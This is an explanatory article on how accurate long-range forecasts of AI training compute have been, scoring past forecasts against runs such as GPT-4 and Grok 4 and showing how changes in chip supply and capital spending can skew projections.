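# How robust long-range forecasts of AI training compute are to changes in investment and chip supply

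## What does a forecast of AI training compute predict?

Developers train an AI model by having computers work through a large body of data and adjust the numbers inside the model until its output improves. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes for one model. A forecast of training compute is an estimate of how much arithmetic the largest training runs will use in some future year. The figure matters to researchers because models have tended to improve as developers used more compute to train them, a pattern known as the scaling laws. It matters to regulators because, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes, several governments impose extra requirements on any model whose training compute exceeds a set threshold.

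Many forecasters estimate training compute from an input that is easier to observe, such as capital spending or chip output, and their forecasts go wrong when the trend in that input changes. The size of the error depends on what they were forecasting, because "compute" can mean several quantities that grow at different rates.

### The unit and the largest runs

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers that a computer stores with a fractional part. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and its successor GPT-4 about 2.1 × 10²⁵, almost 10,000 times as much. The largest training run with a public estimate is for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research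 organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. FLOP per second instead measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. A run's total FLOP is that speed multiplied by the time the chips spend working.

A frontier training run is one of the largest carried out up to its date, so the compute needed to qualify rises over time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is 4x to 6x a year. Over five years, growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by about 1,000, and growth of 6x a year multiplies it by nearly 7,800. A five-year forecast is therefore uncertain by a factor of nearly eight, even if nothing unexpected happens to investment or chip supply.

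The most recent part of the trend line also has the weakest support. Epoch AI has only limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025, because their developers don't disclose it, and the leading closed models of 2026 have no public compute estimates. The largest training run to date probably used more compute than Grok 4's, but outsiders cannot confirm that growth of 5x a year has continued.

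### One run, one company, the world

Data on chips are better. Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

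A company's compute stock is all the AI chips it has installed or rents. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported roughly 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that these capacities correspond to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, which is growth of roughly 4x a year. The 90% interval for the 2025 estimate is 1.25 to 2.19 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the conversion assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia had sold some months earlier.

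Most chips in such a stock are never used for a record training run. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference (running finished models for users). The other half went to research, and a large part of that probably went to experiments, as it had in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

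The world's stock of AI compute is larger still and grows more slowly. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips can take months to enter use after delivery. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The stock about tripled during 2025. More recently it grew 2.6x in a year, according to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

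The stock is different from the flow, which is the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. The flow grew about 6x in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the first rush of demand after ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5x a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

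If sales grow at a steady 2.5x a year, the accumulated stock of compute also grows 2.5x a year, and the latest year's sales make up 60% of it (1 − 1/2.5). If sales then stopped growing, the stock would still grow by 60% the following year.

Confusing these series can change a forecast several-fold. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues started from about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres, applied a doubling time of nine months, and arrived at 200 million chips by the end of 2028. But nine months is the doubling time of newly sold computing power, not of the number of chips installed. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6x a year since 2015, which leaves about 1.6x a year for growth in the number of chips. With growth split this way, there would be far fewer than 200 million chips at the end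 of 2028, even if total computing power grew tenfold.

The largest training run can grow 5x a year while the world's chip capacity grows about 2.5x, mostly because a run uses so little of the total. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts the share at about 2.5% of installed capacity while a run is under way. Developers can raise that share, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a larger part of the world's chips. They can also train for longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that longer training contributed about a third of all scaling since 2018.

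Training runs can't keep getting longer or taking a larger share of the world's AI chips indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, if the largest run's compute keeps growing 5x a year while the stock of AI chips grows 2.5x, the run's share of the stock must double every year. Starting from 2.5%, that share would reach 100% in a little over five years. Growth in the largest run therefore has to slow towards growth in the stock well before then, unless chip production speeds up.

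### Counting from money and counting from chips

There are two common ways to break training compute into factors. One starts with money:

training compute (FLOP) = spending on the run ($) × price-performance (FLOP per $)

"Spending on the run" means the cost of the chip time that the run uses. It is much smaller than capital expenditure (capex), the money that companies put into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. If the trends in *AI in 2030* continue, the computers for the largest models of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, while developing a single model would cost billions, with the hardware's cost spread over its useful life. A developer's total compute bill also covers experiments and service to customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts such a bill at nearly $10 billion for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, including infrastructure.

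A training run the size of Grok 4's uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would cost $500 million if a dollar bought 10¹⁸ FLOP, a round number assumed for illustration. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5x a year and that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys rises 1.49x. At those rates, the next year's run would cost $1.75 billion, each dollar would buy 1.49 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the run would use 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is growth of 5.2x, close to the 5x that Epoch AI measures directly. The match could be much worse in any single year because price-performance moves in jumps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to account for most new spending.

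The other breakdown starts with chip supply:

training compute (FLOP) = computation per unit of chip area (FLOP per second per mm²) × chip area produced (mm²) × share of that area used in one run × duration of the run (seconds)

A training run uses chips from several years of production, but under steady growth the accumulated chip area grows at the same rate as yearly output. Performance per chip, which grows 1.6x a year, is a rough proxy for performance per unit of area, because some newer chips are also bigger. New computing power grows 2.5x a year, so chip area must grow about 1.56x. Longer training runs contribute another factor of 1.4. Together, these three factors give 3.5x growth a year. For training compute to grow 5x, the share of the world's chips used in one run must also rise about 1.43x, for example from 2.5% to 3.6%.

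Nobody has measured that last factor. It is whatever the other factors leave unexplained, so the supply side balances by construction and the match proves nothing. The size of individual sites is a partial check. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centre has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year, which is faster than chip supply has grown. Longer training runs would raise that to 4.6x a year, which is within the measured range.

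Older data fit less well. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues attributed the 4.1x annual growth in training compute since 2010 mainly to larger machines. But by Epoch AI's summary, the performance of the leading machines in their dataset grew only 2.5x a year, which together with longer training runs gives 3.5x annual growth in training compute. The gap may exist because the periods differ and because developers have moved to less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed each time the precision halves. Even so, a forecaster who needs the share to keep rising should treat that rise as an assumption.

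"Chip area" also stands for several products that are needed together. A processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked memory that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It also needs advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins processor and memory into one AI chip. Output can grow only as fast as the scarcest of these inputs, called the binding constraint. Every addition to capacity also has a lead time, the delay between the decision to build it and its first use, which is about two years for a gigawatt-scale data centre.

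Calculating training compute from spending must give the same answer as calculating it from chip supply. Let A be the chip area used in the run, T the run's duration, e the operations per second from each square millimetre, and r the price of using one square millimetre for one second. From chip supply, training compute is e × A × T. From spending, it is spending (r × A × T) multiplied by price-performance (e/r), which is also e × A × T because r cancels.

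In the year worked through above, the area-time in the run (A × T) grew 3.1x while spending grew 3.5x, so the price of chip area rose about 12%. Each unit of area did 1.6 times the work at 1.12 times the price, so price-performance rose 1.43x. The measured increase was 1.49x, and the difference is well within the error of the inputs.

The identity holds at any price, but a forecaster has to assume one, and the two methods can disagree when that assumption is wrong. Suppose developers double their spending in a year when memory makers cannot add output. The price of chip time doubles and nobody gets more compute, but a money-based forecast that keeps price-performance on its old trend shows twice as much. A milder case occurred in 2026, when supply was tight. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30%, so a renter's dollar bought nearly a quarter less chip time.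 If buyers instead withdraw and chip sellers cut their margins, compute falls by less than spending does, and the same forecast is too low. Long contracts can delay these price changes, so the two methods may disagree for a year or more before prices adjust.

### The kinds of forecast

Forecasters use these pieces in five main ways.

- Trend extrapolation carries a past growth rate forward, as *AI in 2030* does when it goes from 4–5x a year to models in 2030 with 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing.
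- Spending models project what developers and their backers will pay, from capex plans, revenue or the size of the economy, and multiply by price-performance.
- Production models add up the processors, memory and packaging that suppliers can deliver, then assume how much of the result goes into one run.
- Ceilings set by constraints are estimates of the largest run that power, chips or data would allow by a given date, whether or not anyone pays for it; Epoch AI has published a set for 2030.
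- Expert surveys collect numbers from specialists and leave the method to each respondent.

Published forecasts often combine trend extrapolation with an analysis of constraints. *AI in 2030* first extrapolates the trend in training compute, then examines whether investment, data, hardware and electricity could sustain it.

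## How accurate have past forecasts of AI training compute been?

Past forecasts of training compute range from almost exactly right to more than 50,000 times too high. Errors of that size are easiest to measure in orders of magnitude, where a forecast ten times too high has an error of 1 and one twice too high has an error of 0.3.

The compute figures used to check forecasts are themselves estimates. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figure for Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, is based mostly on xAI statements that Epoch AI describes as often vague. We can therefore infer little about a forecast's quality from an error of 0.3 or less.

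### The 3.4-month doubling

In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a post better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the training compute of about fifteen prominent AI systems. Training compute rose 300,000-fold from the earliest, AlexNet (a 2012 image classifier), to the latest, AlphaGo Zero (a 2017 system that learned Go by playing against itself). That is a doubling every 3.4 months, or about 11x a year.

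When a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the arithmetic operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed efficiency, usually 33%. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

Training compute grew mostly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Faster chips explain little of the growth. In OpenAI's sample calculations, AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, while a later project, Neural Architecture Search, used 800 chips for 28 days. The later project used 400 times as many chips for about five times as long, but each chip was only 2.7 times as fast. Budgets could grow this fast because they started very small. Even in 2018, OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars.

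OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years" but warned that past data could not show how long. Its co-founder Greg Brockman was firmer, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the growth to continue for five years on proven hardware (quoted in Carey 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends*).

Extending the trend to mid-2025 shows how the error builds up. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the run used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, 93 months after AlphaGo Zero. At one doubling every 3.4 months:

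number of doublings = 93 / 3.4 ≈ 27.35

growth = 2^27.35 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁸

projected run = 1.6 × 10²³ × 1.7 × 10⁸ ≈ 2.7 × 10³¹ FLOP

The projection was about 55,000 times higher than the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Grok 4 used. At Grok 4's cost of roughly one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the projected run would have cost $27 trillion.

Almost all of this error comes from the growth rate. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, the compute of the largest run doubled about every eight months, or grew 2.8x a year. Assuming 11x a year instead adds 0.6 orders of magnitude of error for each year of the forecast. Even if the compute estimates for both runs were wrong by a factor of three, in whichever directions affect the result most, the total error would change by less than one order of magnitude.

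OpenAI never gave a figure for 2025, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole error of 4.7 orders of magnitude to it. Brockman's statement is a better test. The five years it covered ended in mid-2023, when the trend from AlphaGo Zero would have reached about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest run with a public estimate at that point was GPT-4's, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his forecast was too high by 3.9 orders of magnitude.

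A forecaster in 2012 could have made an equally large error in the other direction. In a later addendum, OpenAI found that training compute had doubled only about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Extending that rate from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero gives a sixfold increase. The real increase was 300,000-fold, so the forecast would have been 4.7 orders of magnitude too low after little more than five years. Growth had been fairly steady for half a century, but the forecast would have missed a change in how much researchers were willing to spend.

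OpenAI also noticed that the booms and busts in AI funding before 2012 had little effect on training compute. This is weak evidence that a bust would have little effect now, because the estimates for that period are accurate only to within an order of magnitude and no training run back then cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Predictions that the trend would break

Two of the early forecasts were arguments that growth of 11x a year could not last. In one, published in July 2018 soon after OpenAI's analysis, Carey asked how long anyone could pay for the trend. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. After allowing for the falling price of computation, he found that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

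He then compared this with the most anyone might spend. A large technology company could perhaps afford $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year, and the trend would reach that amount in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could perhaps afford $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, which the trend would reach in five to six years. Specialised hardware that made computation another 1,000 times cheaper would add three or four years. The trend therefore had to end within 3.5 to 10 years.

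Carey was right that the trend would end, but it ended long before anyone ran out of money. GPT-3, in 2020, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had used in 2017. Carey's limit for private companies works out at about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2022. GPT-4, released a year later, used about a fiftieth of that, and Grok 4 still used less than half. Carey had said that his figures were upper bounds and that growth might stop sooner, but they were badly misleading if read as a forecast of what companies would do.

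Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated the calculation with newer prices. At Google's cloud rates, one petaflop/s-day cost about $450. If training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, a run would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the price of computation halved every two years, the cost would pass US GDP by May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might have broken already.

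Lohn and Musser's trend line stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 appeared, 5.5 times the compute GPT-3 actually used. The line in the worked example, which starts from AlphaGo Zero and doubles every 3.4 months, reaches about a million petaflop/s-days by the same date, roughly 50 times as much as Lohn and Musser's. Extended to July 2025, Lohn and Musser's line overshoots Grok 4 by 2.9 orders of magnitude, while the worked example's overshoots it by 4.7. Both lines use the same growth rate, so the difference of almost two orders of magnitude comes from the starting point alone.

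CSET's *AI and Compute* also checked the trend against chip supply. It estimated that 35 million AI chips a year were reaching data centres, and found that by December 2025 a single training run on the trend would need every one of them for three years. The estimate was far too high. Satariano and colleagues later put the number of AI chips in all the world's data centres at about 20 million. But this hardly affects the conclusion, because the trend is so steep that a tenfold error in the chip count moves the date by about a year. On a slower trend of 5x a year, the same error would move it by 17 months.

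The report was less accurate about what would happen after the break. It predicted that progress would rest "far more on a shift towards efficiency" than on massive increases in compute. It also said some experts doubted that developers could spread the training of models like GPT-3 over many more chips. Its example of an extreme training run was a model with 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which would need 83,000 chips for a year and cost over $2 billion. The report said a nation-state could afford this. At the report's assumed chip speed, the run would use about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Three years later, xAI, a private company, used more compute than that to train Grok 4, for around $500 million.

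CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later correctly described growth in the compute of the largest models as slower than in the 2010s. Slower growth can still be very fast. At 5x a year, compute grows a thousandfold in a little over four years. Carey, Lohn and Musser all correctly showed that one growth rate was impossible, but none of them proposed another, so no forecast error can be calculated for their work in the years after the break.

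### Forecasts that came close

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did forecast a specific path for spending. Cotra needed one to work out when developers could afford training runs comparable to various estimates of the computation behind human intelligence. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this figure would then double every two years until it reached about 1% of GDP. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, so her figure for 2025 was too high by 0.3 orders of magnitude.

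The years after 2025 will be a harder test of Cotra's spending path. From then on, she has spending doubling every two years, or growing 1.4x a year, while Epoch AI finds that training costs have recently risen 3.5x a year. If that rate continues, actual spending will grow 0.4 orders of magnitude a year faster than her path.

The researchers who later formed Epoch AI re-estimated the trend in early 2022, using many more systems than OpenAI had. They found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022, or grew 4.3x a year. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated growth at 4–5x a year, and *AI in 2030* later extrapolated that rate. The table below projects compute from GPT-3 using the 2022 estimate and from GPT-4 using the 2024 estimate.

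| Forecast | What it leaned on | Prediction | Outcome | Error (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018, extended from AlphaGo Zero | Past growth in chips per run and budgets | 2.7 × 10³¹ FLOP in July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | +4.7 |
| Carey, 2018 | Limits on spending | Trend ends within 3.5–10 years | Broken by 2020 | Correct limit, no level given |
| Cotra, 2020 | Assumed spending | $1 billion run in 2025 | About $500 million | +0.3 |
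| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Cost and chip supply | Trend breaks by about 2025 | Broken by 2020 | Correct limit, no level given |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Past growth in compute | 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Past growth in compute | 5.3–9.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.0 to +0.3 |

The near-perfect score for 2022 was partly luck. The same growth rate overshoots by 1.4 orders of magnitude if it starts from AlphaGo Zero, which was exceptionally large for its time. The 2022 analysis also fitted a separate line to the largest models, with a doubling time of about ten months. A forecaster interested in record training runs might well have chosen that line, and their forecast would have been 1.4 orders of magnitude too low.

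Only about a year of the 2024 estimate's forecast has a known outcome. The runs that confirm it, Grok 3 and Grok 4, both came from xAI, so the forecast's apparent accuracy depends on one unusually aggressive buyer of chips. Without xAI, the largest training run in the first half of 2025 is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative. Compared with that run, a forecast based on growth of 4–5x a year is 0.5 to 0.7 orders of magnitude too high.

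### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Some people forecast by generation instead of by year. Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as its predecessor. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

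Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, the pattern overshot GPT-5 by at least 1.2 orders of magnitude. Elsewhere, Epoch AI uses a cost of around $200 million for GPT-4.5's main training stage, which would buy about three times that much compute at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. The pattern would still have overshot GPT-5 by at least 0.7 orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers divide compute between pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of general data, and in post-training, developers refine it for particular kinds of work. Until recently, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found new post-training methods for "reasoning" models, which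 work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance.

In Epoch AI's illustration, a model trained with the old methods needs $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The new methods achieve the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, so the final run costs about a ninth as much.

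This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and get a still better one. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Post-training at a new scale takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and high-quality training problems, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI has not published its reasons, so this account is an inference from its circumstances, but it fits with the company's spending. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the training run for its flagship model shrank that year.

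GPT-5 does not contradict forecasts of the largest training run, because Grok 4 set a record. But the trend in record runs would have overestimated the compute of a typical leading model by more than a factor of ten. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, while growth of 5x a year would have given 56 times.

The case also shows that the trend assumes bigger runs are the best use of developers' money and time, and for about a year they weren't. Epoch AI expects this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, post-training would match it after eight months, and further growth in post-training would then require much larger runs overall. Developers have also kept adding chips while their runs stayed small, so the size of their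 runs could jump suddenly. But they may run short of good pretraining data or of problems for post-training.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no public estimate of its training compute, so the prediction has not been scored.

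The same problem affects every forecast of growth after mid-2025. Epoch AI lists models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but gives no compute figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It includes these eight because of their performance and the chips their developers had. Epoch AI usually estimates missing figures from benchmark scores, but this fails for reasoning models because they also use extra compute while answering.

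Missing data make it harder to prove a forecast too high than too low. The largest training run with a public estimate is only a lower bound on the largest run. One credible disclosure could prove a forecast too low, but a forecast of fast growth is fairly hard to refute while developers disclose little, because a larger run may exist that nobody has announced.

A forecast of the number of large models is harder to check. In February 2025, Epoch AI counted one notable model above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 3, and extrapolated to about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The count covers only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, so it could fall far short of the forecast simply because developers disclose less. *AI in 2030* and the compute forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027*, a forecast that starts from chip supply, also depend on data that developers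 no longer publish.

Even with full disclosure, forecasters would have to agree on what to count as training compute. Developers now use large models to write training data for smaller ones. Including the larger model's compute in the smaller model's total can make the same training run look several times bigger.

### How error grows with the horizon

Half a dozen forecasts are too few to show how wrong the next one is likely to be, and two of these didn't predict a level of compute that can be scored. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, avoided this problem by pooling thousands of forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors and polystyrene. They studied cost, which tends to fall by a fairly steady percentage each year.

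The usual way to extrapolate such a series is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost. This treats each departure from the line as temporary, so that a bad year has no effect on later ones. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change, called the drift, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Every forecast starts from the latest value. A shock this year shifts all later years, and the series has no tendency to return to its old path.

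To forecast τ years ahead, they took the average change over the past m years and continued it. The error has two sources. New shocks accumulate, which adds K²τ to the expected squared error. The forecaster has also measured the drift imperfectly, and this mistake repeats every year, which adds K²τ²/m. With a correction for the fact that K is an estimate as well:

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

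At short horizons, accumulated shocks cause most of the error. When the forecast horizon is longer than the period covered by the data (τ > m), the error in the estimated drift contributes more. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of this formula, as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of past data | With 16 years of past data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
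| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

If growth in a typical year differs from its average by a factor of two, a five-year forecast based on five years of past data will typically be wrong by a factor of about 22, and one based on sixteen years by a factor of about 7.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with a backtest, which they call hindcasting. For every technology and possible starting year, they estimated the drift using only the previous five years of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if shocks were independent. A better-than-average year tended to be followed by another, so errors accumulated faster. There was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

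Adding a driver, such as total production, to a forecast may not make it much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's law, in which cost falls steadily with time, with Wright's law, in which cost falls as total production rises. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. In the vast majority of cases, the two were wrong in the same direction by a similar amount, so agreement between two such methods is weak evidence that either is right.

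Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. In their data, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement (in natural logarithms), which gives about 1.9 for growth of 11x a year. With that K, a forecast for July 2025 based on the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero has a typical error of 5.1 orders of magnitude, and the actual error was 4.7. By this standard, the error in OpenAI's trend was not unusual, and five years of very fast growth were a poor basis for a forecast of almost eight years.

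The same calculation for growth of 5x a year, measured over five years and projected for another five, gives a typical error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x a year spans only 0.9 orders of magnitude over that period, because it describes uncertainty about past growth and leaves out future shocks. The figure of 2.4 is probably too pessimistic, because it extrapolates the relation between speed of improvement and shocks well beyond the data. The fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved 2.3x a year.

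AI training compute only partly meets the model's assumptions. Farmer and Lafond tested unit costs, and the nearest equivalent in AI is price-performance, which accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute. The rest comes from higher spending, and the backtest did not cover budget decisions. The record for training compute also can't fall, so it stayed the same when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute, whereas the price of a chemical may go up after a bad year.

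The model also assumes a constant drift, but the doubling time of training compute fell from two years to 3.4 months and then lengthened again. A long window can average over such changes. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, errors shrank as they used more past data, up to 16 years. A forecaster in late 2017 using 16 years of data would have combined eleven years of slow growth with five of fast growth and found a doubling time of about eight months, almost exactly what followed. The close match is a coincidence, because estimates for older systems may be off by a factor of ten, which would shift the forecast for 2025 by half an order of magnitude. The forecast would still have been far better than one based on only the latest five years.

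Limits on growth are a more serious problem. A random walk has no bounds, but training compute is limited by the economy's output and the world's stock of AI chips. If current trends continue, then in a little over five years the largest training run would need that entire stock, so a ten-year projection at 5x a year could be too high by much more than it could be too low.

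## How reliable is a forecast that rests on investment?

The economy's output ultimately limits training compute, but companies and their investors may stop spending long before they reach that limit. A spending-led forecast starts from planned capex and works down to a single training run. Capex plans are easy to find because large companies publish them, but each step from the plan to the run needs an assumption, and the plans have been changing quickly.

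### From capital spending to a training run

The calculation multiplies several factors:

training compute (FLOP) = capex ($) × share spent on AI chips × chip speed per dollar (FLOP per second per $) × share of those chips used in one run × efficiency × duration (seconds)

Take a company with capex of $140 billion, and assume that half of it goes on AI chips. *GATE* (2025), a paper in which Epoch AI presents an economic model of AI automation, puts the price of an Nvidia H100 at about $30,000 and its speed at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that price the company could buy 2.3 million H100s. Suppose one run uses a quarter of them for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) at 40% of their peak speed:

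2.3 × 10²¹ × 0.25 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is four times what Grok 4 used. Only the chip's price and speed come from a source, and the other inputs are round numbers for illustration.

An error in any factor makes the forecast wrong by the same factor. If capex, the price of chips and the two shares are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the forecast will typically be off by a factor of about 2.2. If all four errors push the forecast in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of about five. The other three factors are less well documented than capex, so a forecaster with good capex figures may still know little about the training run's compute.

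A forecast based on investment can easily count the same chips twice. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, so the chips they use already appear in other companies' capex, and adding the rental bills to that capex double-counts them. The forecast can also easily get the timing wrong, because a company pays for land and buildings well before it switches on the chips inside them.

### Higher spending does not always buy more compute

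On 29 April 2026, Meta (2026) raised its capex plan for the year from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. It attributed the increase to higher component prices and, "to a lesser extent", to extra data centre costs for capacity in future years. The press release has no breakdown by component, so the share due to memory is unknown.

Neither reason implies more compute in 2026, but a forecaster who assumed that price-performance would follow its old trend would have raised the estimate of Meta's new compute by 8%, in line with the midpoint of the plan.

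An error of 8% is small next to the growth in Meta's spending. Its capex in 2025 was $72.2 billion, according to Gerut (2026), so the April plan was an increase of about 87%. But the April statement gives reasons only for the latest change, not for the whole increase. If the things Meta buys had become 20% more expensive over the year, spending 87% more would have bought only 56% more of them.

GATE has an equation for this effect at the scale of the world economy. In simplified notation:

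cost = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a)

Here x is the compute added in a year, as a multiple of the existing stock, and the cost is measured against what the existing stock would cost at ordinary prices. The parameter a determines how soon costs start to climb, and χ determines how steeply they climb. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2, because chip factories take years to build and depend on specialised equipment.

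With a = 1 and χ = 3, chosen for illustration, adding as much compute as already exists costs 2.3 times the ordinary price. If buyers then double their budget, they get 47% more new compute. If they halve it, they get 35% less. A forecast that assumes fixed prices would show a 100% increase and a 50% decrease. The forecast's error in any year depends on suppliers' spare capacity, which the equation leaves out.

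### The record of capex estimates

Investment analysts estimate each large company's capex several years ahead, and compute forecasts commonly start from the average of these estimates (the consensus). Recently the consensus has been far too low. A Barron's analysis from August 2026, carried by Mint (2026), found that analysts' estimates of fiscal 2027 capex for five hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) had risen by an average of 183% since the first estimates. The usual revision over the past decade was 33%.

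| Company | Rise in estimated capex for fiscal 2027 | Latest estimate as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% | 3.7 |
| Oracle | 262% | 3.6 |
| Meta | 162% | 2.6 |
| Amazon | 147% | 2.5 |
| Microsoft | 78% | 1.8 |

An average rise of 183% means the latest estimates were 2.8 times the first ones, a difference of 0.45 orders of magnitude. These revisions don't measure forecast error, because nobody yet knows what the companies will spend in fiscal 2027. If spending collapsed, the first estimates could still turn out to be closer.

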